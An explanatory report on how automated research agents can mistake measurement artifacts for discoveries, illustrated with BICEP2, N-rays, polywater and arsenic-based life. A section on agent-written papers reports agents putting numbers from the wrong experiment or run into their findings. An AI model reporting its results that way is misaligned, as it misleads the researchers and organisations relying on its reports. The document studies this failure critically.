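# Automated research agents that report measurement artifacts as discoveries

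## What measurement artifacts and research agents are

A measurement artifact is an effect that comes from the measuring, sampling or analysis process but can be mistaken for a fact about the thing under study. For some years, biochemists took the mesosome, a structure they saw inside bacteria under the electron microscope, for a previously unknown part of the cell. It was a side effect of how they prepared their samples (Feest, 2022, *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*). A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that plans studies, runs code or instruments, interprets the results and writes them up.

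A faulty sensor and a new physical effect can produce exactly the same reading, so a research agent that gets an unexpected result cannot tell from the number alone whether it reflects a fault in the agent's procedure or a discovery. Which one the agent reports depends on what it can find out about how the number was produced, and on how hard it looks for a mundane cause before settling on an interesting one.

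Agents working alone have not been good at telling false results from true ones. *InquiTree* (2026) describes a test environment in which agents worked through lines of research drawn from real papers, and researchers occasionally gave them a plausible but false experimental result. The researchers counted how often agents responded to these planted results by ordering the study again. Many models distinguished false results from true ones at about chance level, and they could do even worse when working through the full research process. The count is a rough measure of suspicion because an agent might doubt a result without repeating the study.

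### The loop of a research agent

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts scientific AI by how much of the work it takes over. An assistant searches literature or writes code under close human direction. An "agentic scientific system" runs a chain of computational steps and prepares a report. A self-driving laboratory chooses, carries out and analyzes physical experiments within a set domain. A full AI scientist also revises its hypotheses based on what it finds. The term research agent covers every category beyond the assistant, including The AI Scientist, which takes a machine learning idea through to a finished manuscript, and the A-Lab, a robot laboratory for making new materials.

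Research agents follow much the same loop in every field. The agent reads some literature and picks a question it can test. It writes the code or the instrument instructions and runs the experiment. It reduces the output to a few numbers and compares them with what it expected. It then drafts a paper with figures, and another call to a language model, instructed to act as a referee, reviews the draft. Depending on the review, the agent may return to an earlier step or move on to the next question. The pipeline is the whole chain from instrument or dataset through code to reported number. The run record is the logs, code, data and intermediate outputs that the agent leaves behind.

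People used to check every one of these steps, often without thinking of it as checking. A supervisor asked whether the question made sense. A technician knew that one of the pumps made the detector noisy. The student who wrote the analysis code had also looked at the raw data, and co-authors asked where a number came from. Hardly any of these checks appeared in a protocol, so they are easy to leave out when somebody automates it.

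In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), a system of agents conceived, ran and wrote up three psychology studies with human participants. People launched and monitored the experiment, and afterwards chose among versions of the figures on cosmetic grounds. They took no part in the analysis, plotting or drafting, the stages at which an odd number gets interpreted. Experts reviewed the finished manuscripts, but they saw only what the agent chose to include. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, make the same point about organizations that act on agents' reports, where the people who read the reports often never see the code, the logs or the intermediate files.

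### What makes an effect an artifact

"Artifact" also has an older and more common meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the word from the Latin for "made by skill" and defines an artifact as an object that someone made for a purpose, such as a tool; the sense in experimental science, a result that does not reflect a natural phenomenon, is a special use. Software engineers follow the older meaning. For instance, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) uses "artifact" for the things an agent produces as it works. This report treats those things as part of the run record and uses "artifact" only for unwanted effects.

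The distinction between data and phenomena in *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) helps explain what an artifact is unwanted in relation to. Data are the records that one particular set-up yields, such as thermometer readings, photographs of particle tracks or test scores. Phenomena are stable features of the world that researchers infer from the data. The paper's simplest example is the melting point of lead, about 327 degrees Celsius. Researchers estimate it from the mean of a series of slightly different thermometer readings rather than observing it. A theory of metals can explain why lead melts at that temperature, but no theory explains why one reading came out a little high, because that depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer, the observer's eyesight and many other factors.

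Phenomena can also be detected in more than one way. In 1973, physicists at two laboratories with quite different equipment detected weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles. CERN in Geneva used some 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, of which roughly 100 seemed to show the effect. The American laboratory NAL used records from electronic detectors, and in the crucial run 8 of about 330 counted as evidence. Bogen and Woodward add in a footnote that people will suspect an artifact if an alleged phenomenon shows up in only one very specialized body of data, or if its character changes with the details of the detection procedure.

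A phenomenon is a stable feature of the world that different methods can detect. A finding is a statement, offered to others as knowledge, that a result shows a phenomenon. An artifact does little damage in a log file but causes trouble when an agent or a person turns it into a finding. A chance fluctuation is a pattern that arises from random scatter and tends to vanish with more data.

An anomaly is a result that departs from expectation and whose cause nobody yet knows. In 1998, as Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unknown Unknowns*, two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down, but their measurements indicated that it was speeding up. Astronomers worked through every mundane cause they could think of, including dust, calibration errors and biased selection of the observed objects, before they accepted that the acceleration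 was real. Each of these was a rival explanation, meaning one that needs no new phenomenon. If dust had explained the result, the anomaly would have been classified as an artifact.

*Distinguishing scientific results from experimental artifacts* (Moore, 2022) describes how the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen watched two synthetic biologists at Princeton struggle for months with reviewers who called their main result an artifact. The biologists replied that the reviewers misunderstood the word. Dan-Cohen looked for a standard definition, found none, and worked out a two-part definition with the philosopher Carl Craver. The causal part is that something interferes with the chain of causes that should lead from the thing under study to the observation. The pragmatic part is that the researcher's aim determines which chain is the right one. For example, kidney stones make an ultrasound image sparkle.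 An anatomist would consider the sparkle an artifact because nothing in the kidney sparkles, while a doctor would see it as a sign of a stone.

This makes artifacts partly a matter of opinion, because somebody has to choose the aim. Once they have, whether the right causes produced the observation is a question of fact. The choice of aim matters for agents because they can redraft a research question in seconds, and if the question changes after the data are in, so does the standard for calling something an artifact.

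Feest treats an experimental result as a conclusion inferred from data, with the inference resting on assumptions about the set-up. In a 1988 psychology experiment, participants who held a pen between their teeth, which contracts the smiling muscles, rated cartoons as slightly funnier than participants who held it with their lips. To conclude that the muscles affect the feeling, researchers must assume that the pen really worked the smiling muscles, that the ratings measured amusement, and that nothing else interfered, such as a wish to please the experimenter. For Feest, if researchers draw the conclusion and one of these assumptions is false, the conclusion is an artifact. This report instead uses "artifact" for the effect and "finding" for the claim. Feest's version is useful for research agents because it directs attention to assumptions that an agent could state and test.

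The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes strategies that experimenters use to persuade themselves that the assumptions hold. The list owes much to Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiment. Experimenters can check whether a new spectrometer reproduces the known lines of hydrogen, or eliminate the plausible sources of error one by one. They can also look at the same cell through microscopes that work on different physical principles, because, as the philosopher Ian Hacking argued, it would be a preposterous coincidence if unrelated instruments produced the same false pattern. None of these strategies guarantees a correct result, alone or in combination, and all of them take effort beyond the measurement itself.

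### Offset and scatter

A small model shows why artifacts are harder to get rid of than chance fluctuations. Suppose that every reading an instrument gives is a sum of three parts:

measured value = true effect + fixed offset + random scatter

The scatter varies from reading to reading and is as likely to be positive as negative, while the offset is the same each time. In the example of melting lead, scatter arises because the observer notices the melting a little sooner on one trial and a little later on the next. The offset arises because there is always a small gap between the metal and the temperature sensor, so the reading never quite matches the temperature of the sample. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove this offset. Persistent errors like this are called systematic errors.

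Averaging reduces scatter because positive and negative errors cancel. If single readings have a standard deviation of *s*, the mean of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. This is the standard error, which indicates how far scatter alone is likely to move the mean. To judge whether an effect differs from zero, researchers divide the measured mean by its standard error to get the significance, which physicists count in "sigmas". A mean one standard error from zero is unremarkable. Scatter alone puts the mean three or more standard errors from zero, in either direction, about 0.27 percent of the time.

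Now suppose the true effect is 0, the offset is 60 and the standard deviation of the scatter is 600. With 100 readings, the standard error is 600/√100 = 60, so the offset typically shows up as an effect of one standard error, which is too small to publish. With 10,000 readings, the standard error falls to 600/√10,000 = 6, but the offset is still 60, which is now ten standard errors.

| Number of readings | Standard error | Offset in standard errors | Chance of a mean more than 3 standard errors above zero | The same chance with no offset |
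|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 900 | 20 | 3 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 2,500 | 12 | 5 | 97.7% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 10 | practically 100% | 0.13% |

(The last two columns assume that the scatter follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution.)

Collecting more data, the standard remedy for a doubtful result, makes a chance fluctuation disappear but makes an artifact more convincing. A strict threshold therefore protects against chance fluctuations but not against artifacts. Particle physicists claim a discovery at five sigma, which chance alone would reach about three times in ten million, and they have good reason to be strict. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues list a 2003 particle claim that stood at 4.6 sigma and then failed to replicate, and a 2015 excess at the Large Hadron Collider that reached 3.9 sigma before further data removed it. However, the offset in the table passes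 five sigma with 2,500 readings, and it would pass any other threshold with enough readings.

The textbook answer is to include the possible offset in the error estimate. If the researchers in the example know that their instrument may be off by about 60, they combine this with the standard error of 6 as √(6² + 60²). The total uncertainty is then a little over 60, which reduces the ten-sigma discovery to about one sigma. This works well for what Cruz-Martinez and colleagues call known unknowns, uncertainties that researchers recognize and can estimate. It fails for unknown unknowns and for known errors that people underestimate, because the reported significance is then too high and the calculation doesn't reveal the problem. An agent can compute a standard error in a fraction of a second, but estimating the offset takes knowledge of the apparatus, the sample and the code that the readings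 don't provide.

King counts it as an advantage for automated science that the physical world does not try to deceive the experimenter. That seems right, since opponents in business or war may do so. But the offset in the model still misleads the experimenter, even though no one intended it to.

### Neighboring errors

Scientific claims can also go wrong in several other ways, which call for different remedies. In fraud, somebody intentionally makes a claim that they know the data do not support. Feest excludes fraud from the definition of artifacts because a researcher who has produced an artifact believes that the data are good.

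Language models can write fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, into a paper, and commentators have tended to describe the failures of research agents as fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this description by taking 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written for a public benchmark and tracing each one through the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A search that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the output would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed values. Neither fabrication nor misattribution is a measurement artifact as this report uses the term, because both are errors in reporting results. A correctly reported number can still be an artifact, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a number to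 its source with their tool does not establish that the underlying experiment was sound.

An agent can also have good data and find a correct regularity but be wrong about why it holds. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI scientists that defend general claims against their own data, argues that this matters most at the edge of what is known. An agent with a plausible but wrong mechanism will extrapolate confidently to new conditions and miss the signs that would have surprised someone with the right one. Checks against held-out data from the old conditions do not catch the error. This error differs from an artifact because the effect is real, but the line between the two is not always sharp, as a famous case in cosmology shows.

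### BICEP2: a real signal from the wrong source

BICEP2 was a small telescope at the South Pole that observed the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, between 2010 and 2012. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, which should have produced gravitational waves. These waves would have left a swirling pattern, known as B-modes, in the polarization of the background radiation. In March 2014 the team announced that it had found such a pattern. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) reported an excess of B-modes at more than five sigma. It estimated *r*, the strength of the gravitational waves relative to ordinary ripples in density, at 0.20, and its fit disfavored *r* = 0 at seven sigma.

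The team had checked carefully for artifacts, in part by splitting the data in two, making a map from each part and subtracting one map from the other. The subtraction cancels any pattern in the sky but may well leave one that comes from the instrument. This is a null test, a measurement made where the claimed effect should be absent, so that any remaining signal exposes an artifact. BICEP2 passed, as contamination from the instrument was much smaller than the excess.

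But dust in our galaxy also emits polarized radiation with B-modes in it. Because the dust is in the sky, it cancels in the subtraction just as a signal from the early universe would. Telling the two apart requires comparing frequencies, because dust grows brighter toward higher frequencies in a way that the background radiation does not, and BICEP2 observed only at 150 gigahertz. The team relied on models of the dust, which predicted a signal five to ten times weaker than the excess, and on a comparison with an older instrument at 100 gigahertz, which disfavored dust at only 1.7 sigma. The paper conceded that the data behind the models were too limited to exclude dust as the source of the entire excess.

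Repeating the measurement did not help at first. The Keck Array, a set of similar receivers at the same site, observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, and *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) gives an excess of 5.0 sigma. In the model above, the second instrument had the same offset as the first.

The dispute ended with data from the Planck satellite, which had mapped the polarization of the whole sky at frequencies up to 353 gigahertz, where dust dominates. *Reanalysis of the BICEP2, Keck and Planck Data* (2017) explains that if the swirls at 353 gigahertz lie in the same places and turn in the same direction as those BICEP2 saw, then dust made both. This test requires no assumption about how bright the dust is at 150 gigahertz. The BICEP2 and Planck teams made the comparison together in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015). They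 expected dust to be about 25 times brighter in Planck's band than in BICEP2's, and they found a shared pattern that was much brighter there. They reported strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves, and they could give only an upper limit of 0.12 for *r*.

The excess of B-modes that BICEP2 reported was not an artifact. Two instruments detected it, a satellite detected its counterpart at another frequency, and for an astronomer who studies dust it is a real phenomenon. But the value *r* = 0.20 was an artifact of the analysis, on the definition used here. The fit included gravitational waves but not dust, so any contribution from dust was counted in *r*. The team had warned that allowing for dust would lower the figure, and had conceded that dust might account for the whole excess. The value is also an artifact on Craver and Dan-Cohen's account,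 because the causal chain that produced it began with the wrong cause for the team's question. Someone who regards the excess itself as the result could fairly say that the data were right and the explanation wrong. The lesson for a research agent is much the same on either reading, which is that even a thorough check of the instrument leaves the rest of the pipeline unchecked.

### A bug that gives the same answer every time

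The other hard example is a script that reads every missing entry in a table as zero. If one group of patients has more missing entries than another, its average comes out too low, and the script reports a difference between the groups. Rerunning the script produces exactly the same difference.

An artifact can be repeatable by definition, though people tend to associate artifacts with unrepeatable effects and repeatability with truth. Feest separates two meanings of "reliable" that get mixed up here. In psychology, a measurement is reliable if it gives similar values when repeated, even if nobody knows what it measures. In a more demanding sense, data are reliable if the process that produced them entitles a researcher to use them as evidence for the claim. The script is perfectly reliable in the first sense but not at all in the second. Its output is an artifact because the difference comes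 from the analysis rather than the patients.

In the model, the bug is a pure offset. The scatter between runs is zero, so the standard error is zero for any number of reruns, and a naive significance calculation would return infinity. This matters for agents because rerunning code is their easiest check, and a hundred matching outputs look like a hundred confirmations in a run record, when they only confirm that the computer works. New patients would not help much either if their records have the same gaps and pass through the same script.

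Changing the part of the pipeline that might be at fault does help. One could give the script a table in which the two groups have identical values, then delete some entries from one group at random. The script would still report a difference, and the patients could not be the reason.

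## Three historical errors in the observer or the sample

In each of the three cases below, capable scientists reported a discovery in good faith, but the effect came from the observer's eyes or from impurities in the sample. Repetition did not expose the error, just as it did not for the script that reads missing entries as zero. Somebody had to change the faulty part of the pipeline, which took about a year and a half for N-rays and for arsenic-based life, and about a decade for polywater.

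### N-rays

In 1903 physicists had good reason to expect new kinds of radiation, since they had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity a year later. Prosper-René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, was studying X-rays with a small electric spark as his detector when he noticed changes in the spark's brightness. He attributed them to a new radiation, which he named N-rays after his university.

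The rays passed through aluminum and black paper, while iron and wet cardboard stopped them. Hot lamp filaments gave them off, and so did human bodies and bricks that had lain in the sun. To detect them, an observer sat in a dark room and watched a faint light source, such as a strip of phosphorescent paint, which seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. The American chemist Irving Langmuir, who had heard about the affair from one of the people involved, described the technique in a 1953 talk, later published as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968). Blondlot told observers not to look straight at the light, because that would tire their eyes.

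Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 papers confirming n-rays in less than a year. Over the whole episode, about 120 scientists, most of them working in France, reported detecting the rays. Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain, and Otto Lummer and Heinrich Rubens in Germany, looked for the rays and found nothing.

The confirming laboratories used the same detector as Blondlot, a human eye at the limit of what it can see. Langmuir describes one experiment in which the observer moved a hand in front of a dimly lit sheet of paper, and N-rays were supposed to make the hand easier to see. German physicists who repeated it found that observers saw the hand just as well when it was behind the paper and they didn't know it. They knew where their hand was, and in such dim light that was enough to give them the impression of seeing it.

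Blondlot compared the glow with and without the rays, so a constant offset, like the one in the previous section's model, would have cancelled out. But his observers knew when the rays were supposed to be on, and the error appeared only then.

Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who had also failed to see the rays, visited the laboratory in September 1904. *The n-Rays* (Wood, 1904), his letter to *Nature*, describes the visit, which lasted three hours or more. His hosts first showed him a spark whose brightness was supposed to change when a hand blocked the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the screen and say when his hand was in the way. They never gave a correct answer, and they reported changes while he held his hand still.

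In the next experiment, an aluminum prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, as a glass prism does with light. The observer moved a thin line of phosphorescent paint across the beam and noted where it brightened. In the dark, Wood removed the prism, which would have eliminated the spectrum if the rays had been real, but the observer still reported bright places in the same positions.

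Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to tell from the glow which way he had turned the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. This proves little by itself, because someone guessing has a one in eight chance of being wrong all three times. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dimly lit clock face clearer. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, and his colleague saw the same improvement.

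The supporters had photographs in which the spark looked brighter with the rays than without, and this evidence seemed not to depend on anyone's eyesight. Wood watched an operator make one of these photographs. The operator built up the two images in alternating five-second exposures, shifting the plate by hand, while the spark fluctuated by about 25 percent. If he unconsciously held the plate a fraction of a second longer on the side where he expected more light, the difference would accumulate. Wood proposed a test in which one person would choose between two identical-looking screens, only one of which blocked the rays, and another would expose a dozen plates without knowing the choice.

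Later accounts have embellished the visit. In Langmuir's version, Blondlot tells Wood that N-rays "don't follow the ordinary laws of science". That remark is not in Wood's letter, which names neither Blondlot nor the laboratory. Accounts also differ on whether the editors of *Nature* or a group of physicists sent Wood. But Wood himself described removing the prism in his letter, which was published a week after he wrote it.

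The claim had lasted about eighteen months. Hines, drawing on the historian Mary Jo Nye, reports that the French Academy received only one more confirming account in the following years. Blondlot kept looking for the rays after he retired in 1909.

### Polywater

Polywater was a much harder error to catch, because the strange liquid existed. In 1961 Nikolai Fedyakin, a physicist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water in very narrow quartz tubes and obtained a liquid as thick as syrup. Boris Derjaguin, who directed a laboratory for surface physics in Moscow, improved the method and measured the liquid's properties. It froze at −40°C or below, boiled at 150°C or above, and was 10 to 20 percent denser than ordinary water.

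Western scientists ignored the first Soviet papers. They took notice in 1966, when Derjaguin presented the work at a meeting in Nottingham, and by 1968 laboratories in Britain and the United States were studying the liquid. The favored explanation was that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, hence the name polywater. In 1969 newspapers reported that the Pentagon was worried about a "polywater gap" with the Soviet Union. Only some laboratories could reproduce the liquid.

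The laboratories that succeeded had followed the recipe, which included the source of the contamination. In a filled tube of radius *r*, the area of wall per unit volume of water is 2/*r*, so a tube with a radius of 10 micrometers has a thousand times as much wall per unit volume as one with a radius of 1 centimeter. A trace of dirt or dissolved quartz that nobody would notice in a beaker can make up a large part of such a sample. The method also yielded so little liquid that chemical analysis was difficult. If a laboratory obtained only ordinary water, believers could suppose that it had done the experiment badly, when it may have used cleaner tubes.

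Dissolved substances lower the freezing point of water and raise its boiling point. In a dilute solution, each mole of dissolved particles per kilogram of water lowers the freezing point by about 1.86°C. By that rule, a freezing point of −40°C would require more than 20 moles per kilogram, roughly twenty times the concentration of sea water. The rule is inaccurate for such strong solutions, but the estimate shows that the samples must have contained a large amount of other material rather than a slight impurity.

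Critics suspected contamination early on, and supporters replied that they had taken great care to avoid it. The dispute wasn't settled until researchers measured what was in the liquid. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs analyzed samples and found that they consisted largely of sodium and chlorine. Rousseau then collected his own sweat after a game of handball and found that its infrared spectrum, the pattern of wavelengths that helps identify a substance by what it absorbs, closely resembled that of polywater. Other researchers used an electron microscope and saw small solid particles in the samples, including silica and phospholipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes. These particles accounted for the liquid's syrupy thickness.

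When researchers repeated the original experiments with thoroughly cleaned glassware, the strange properties vanished. This ruled out the remaining possibility that the samples had contained polywater as well as impurities. In August 1973, twelve years after Fedyakin's experiments and seven after the Nottingham meeting, Derjaguin and his colleague N. V. Churaev wrote in *Nature* that the properties were explained by impurities, not polymeric water molecules.

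A research agent that read its numbers from an electronic detector would avoid the weakness behind N-rays. It would still be vulnerable to the polywater error, because running the recipe a hundred times with tubes from the same supplier would produce the syrup each time.

### Arsenic-based life

Mono Lake in California is salty, alkaline and rich in arsenic. Arsenic lies directly below phosphorus in the periodic table, and arsenate, a common form of arsenic, resembles phosphate so closely that it can enter the same chemical reactions in a cell, which is partly why it is poisonous. Phosphate forms part of the backbone of DNA in every known organism. Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a research fellow in NASA's astrobiology program, suspected that some microbe might be able to use arsenate instead of phosphate.

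Wolfe-Simon et al. (2010), in *A Bacterium That Can Grow by Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus*, reported finding such a bacterium, strain GFAJ-1, in sediment from Mono Lake. In a medium high in arsenate with no added phosphate, its numbers rose more than twentyfold in six days. It grew faster with phosphate and no arsenate, and did not grow when neither was added. The argument relied heavily on this last result, because impurities in the salts had left about 3.1 micromoles of phosphate per liter in every version of the medium. The failure to grow suggested that this was too little to live on. However, the control had only two cultures for one measure of growth and one for the other.

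The team next looked for the arsenic inside the cells. They extracted DNA, separated it on a gel, cut out the band and found more arsenic in it than in DNA from cells grown on phosphate. X-ray measurements of whole cells showed arsenic bound to oxygen, with carbon atoms farther out, at distances consistent with arsenate in the backbone of DNA.

*Science* received the manuscript on September 1, 2010, accepted it on November 8 and published it online on December 2, the day of a NASA press conference. Its claim became a finding through peer review and publicity, without confirmation by any other laboratory, and many biologists and chemists rejected it at once. All the support for the claim came from the study itself. Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues (2011) replied to eight published critiques in *Response to Comments on "A Bacterium That Can Grow Using Arsenic Instead of Phosphorus"*. They conceded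 that none of their six lines of evidence was sufficient alone, but they saw no plausible alternative that would explain all of them.

This resembles Hacking's argument that unrelated instruments are unlikely to produce the same false pattern, but the instruments here shared their samples. A mass spectrometer detects arsenic in a band of DNA whether the arsenic is part of the molecule or only stuck to it. The X-ray measurements averaged over everything in the cell, so they could not show that the arsenic was in the DNA.

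The team's best reply was that the cells contained too little phosphorus. Cells grown on arsenate contained about 0.019 percent phosphorus by dry weight, while the team estimated that even a cell that uses phosphorus very sparingly needs 0.13 percent. The team inferred that something else must have been replacing phosphate. But in the second of two experiments listed in the same reply, the cells contained 0.010 percent arsenic and 0.012 percent phosphorus. Since an arsenic atom weighs about 2.4 times as much as a phosphorus atom, that is roughly one atom of arsenic for every three of phosphorus, far too little to make up the shortfall. The team thought that repeated washing might have removed arsenic compounds from the cells. If so, the measurement could not show how much arsenic the cells had been using.

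#### The tests of 2012

Two groups published tests in July 2012. One included Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia and a prominent critic of the 2010 paper, who had obtained the strain from the original team. In *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, this group (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues, 2012) prepared a medium with the same trace of phosphate as the original and purified the DNA much more thoroughly. At first their DNA also contained arsenate, at levels similar to those reported in 2010, but three washes with distilled water removed most of it. Washing would not have removed arsenate built into the DNA backbone unless the bonds broke.

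They then spun the DNA in a dense salt solution, which sorts molecules by density, and measured arsenate in each layer. If arsenic had replaced 4 percent of the phosphorus, as the original team had estimated, the layer with the most DNA should have given about 122,000 counts. It gave 373, and plain water gave 329.

Wolfe-Simon objected that DNA containing arsenic might be too fragile for this procedure. Redfield answered, according to Scientific American, that the group had analyzed all the DNA from the gradient and would have detected any fragments. At 4 percent, about one link in 25 would contain arsenic, and if those links broke, the DNA would fall into very short pieces. But Reaves and colleagues found pieces more than 30,000 units long, which had hardly changed after two months in a refrigerator.

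The other group tested whether the bacterium needed phosphate. *GFAJ-1 is an arsenate-resistant, phosphate-dependent organism* (2012) reports that the strain grew with as little as 1.7 micromoles of phosphate per liter, even with abundant arsenate, but did not grow below 0.3. The original medium contained 3.1 micromoles per liter, which was therefore enough for growth. The paper also describes a few compounds of sugar and arsenate in the cell extracts, but these turned out to form without the bacterium.

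The trace of phosphate does not by itself explain why the cells in the 2010 control failed to grow without arsenate. Reaves and colleagues could not get the strain to grow in the published medium, even with plenty of phosphate, until they added a small amount of an amino acid or similar nutrient. They suggested that an impurity in the original team's arsenate might have served the same purpose. If so, the contaminant that let the cells grow was different from the one that made their DNA look unusual. This remains a guess, because they did not know the supplier or purity of the original arsenate.

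GFAJ-1 does have a remarkable ability to find phosphate among large amounts of arsenate. According to Scientific American's *Controversial “Arsenic Life” Bacterium Prefers Phosphorus After All*, later work found that it goes to extreme lengths to capture traces of phosphorus. The experimental refutation took nineteen months, and the paper then stayed in the literature without a retraction for another thirteen years.

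### Whether to retract an honest error

*Science* retracted the paper on July 24, 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) explains that in 2012 the editors reserved retraction for manipulated data and for problems that authors reported themselves. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief, wrote that the journal now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. He added that the editors saw no fraud or misconduct. Most of the authors signed a letter protesting the retraction and standing by their data.

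Supporters of the retraction mainly wanted to warn readers. In Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, Patricia Foster, a research ethicist at Indiana University, noted that scientists were still citing the paper and said she wanted a caution to appear whenever anyone opened it. Her worry has some basis, since *Effect of arsenate substitution on phosphate repository of cell*, a computational study, cites arsenate in the DNA of GFAJ-1 as a surprising discovery. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, told Retraction Watch that retracting clearly incorrect papers saves other scientists wasted effort. He also asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments in the years since.

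The authors replied that disputes over how well evidence supports a conclusion are a normal part of science. Ariel Anbar, a geochemist at Arizona State University and a co-author, said that journals applying this standard would have to retract half of the published literature. The chemist Steven Benner, who had doubted the claim from the start and said so at the 2010 press conference, also opposed the retraction. He told Scientific American that the paper had met the same fate as many other wrong papers and should remain published as an object lesson. *Science Magazine Retracts NASA Astrobiology Paper* (Cowing, 2025) reproduces a statement in which NASA objected that the journal had singled out one paper and warned against discouraging people who publish intellectually risky results.

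NASA also called the change of policy unprecedented, which is hard to reconcile with the journal's own count of ten retractions for unintended error since 2019. The complaint about selective treatment is better founded. The journal reviewed this paper after journalists asked about it, and Thorp told Retraction Watch that there were no plans to review other papers that had drawn technical critiques.

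The authors' complaint about procedure was stronger. The retraction notice doesn't mention contamination. The editors gave that reason in a separate blog post, which Anbar said they hadn't shown to the authors. Anbar also said the team had dealt with the contamination argument in 2011, but the washing experiment, which tested that argument directly, came a year after their reply. He was right that the 2012 studies departed from the original conditions, since Reaves and colleagues had to add a nutrient. This difference matters much more for the growth results than for the finding that arsenate came off the DNA in water.

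Much of the disagreement is about what a retraction means. If it is a warning, the evidence of 2012 justified one, and the delay did harm. But if readers take it as a mark of disgrace, as they reasonably may when journals mostly use it for fraud, then it punishes people who made their strain available to their critics. A notice that named the error and cleared the authors would have met both concerns, but this one cleared the authors without naming the error.

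### Langmuir's symptoms

Langmuir, who had won the 1932 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had seen honest scientists fool themselves thoroughly and wanted to understand how. In 1929 Bergen Davis of Columbia University and his colleague Barnes reported that alpha particles (bare helium nuclei) captured electrons only at specific voltages. Barnes measured the effect by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. When Langmuir visited, he whispered to the assistant controlling the voltage to change it without telling Barnes. After that, the counts were unrelated to the voltage, and about half of the next twelve were right.

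Langmuir drew six symptoms of what he called pathological science from this case, as well as from N-rays and a supposed radiation from growing plants. The table applies them to the three cases above.

| Symptom | N-rays | Polywater | Arsenic-based life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause produces the effect, whose size does not depend on the cause's strength | Yes; ten bricks did no more than one | Does not apply | No sign of it |
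| The effect is close to the limit of detection, or takes very many measurements to show | Yes | No, though the samples were tiny | Partly; the growth was obvious, the arsenic in the DNA slight |
| Claims of great accuracy | Yes; positions to 0.1 mm from a slit 2 or 3 mm wide | No | No |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ad hoc excuses in reply to criticism | Yes; fatigue and insensitive eyes | Little sign of it | Disputed |
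| Supporters rise to about half, then gradually fade away | Roughly | Roughly, but the end came quickly | No; critics were numerous from the start |

Langmuir used N-rays to write his list of symptoms, so its almost perfect fit to them doesn't test it. Polywater and arsenic-based life came later, and the list fits them badly. It describes errors of perception, in which the effect is faint and varies with the observer's hopes. Contamination can produce a large, steady effect that any competent person can measure. An agent that checked its own results for these symptoms would probably have flagged polywater only for its theory.

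In both later cases, theory gave good reason to doubt the result. Polywater's high boiling point suggested that it was more stable than ordinary water, but if it were, the world's water should have turned into it long ago. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that if polywater existed, there would be an animal that lived by drinking water and excreting polywater. For arsenic, Khedkar's *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists* cites chemists who calculated that the bonds in arsenate DNA would break in water within a second.

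The symptom of ad hoc excuses is harder to apply, because an excuse and a fair reply can look alike until somebody checks them. The arsenic team argued that bonds in large molecules might withstand water better than those in the small molecules chemists had studied. They cited earlier experiments in support, and others could test the idea. By contrast, *2010 arsenic found in DNA* (2012), a blog post, quotes a news report in which Wolfe-Simon says that her paper never claimed that arsenate was in the DNA. The paper had said that arsenate was "incorporated into key biomolecules, specifically DNA".

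Real discoveries have shown the same symptoms. Brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but gives none of them more energy, which looked like an effect independent of its cause until quantum theory explained it. The detectors that first registered gravitational waves in 2015 measured changes in length far smaller than a proton, so the claim combined a barely detectable effect with extreme accuracy. In 1982 Dan Shechtman first saw quasicrystals, which broke what crystallographers regarded as a law, and he later won a Nobel Prize for them. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers saved the theory by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it does not exist.

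Another drawback of the last symptom is that nobody can tell support will fade until it has. The symptoms are useful as reasons to run a test, but they are little help in predicting its result.

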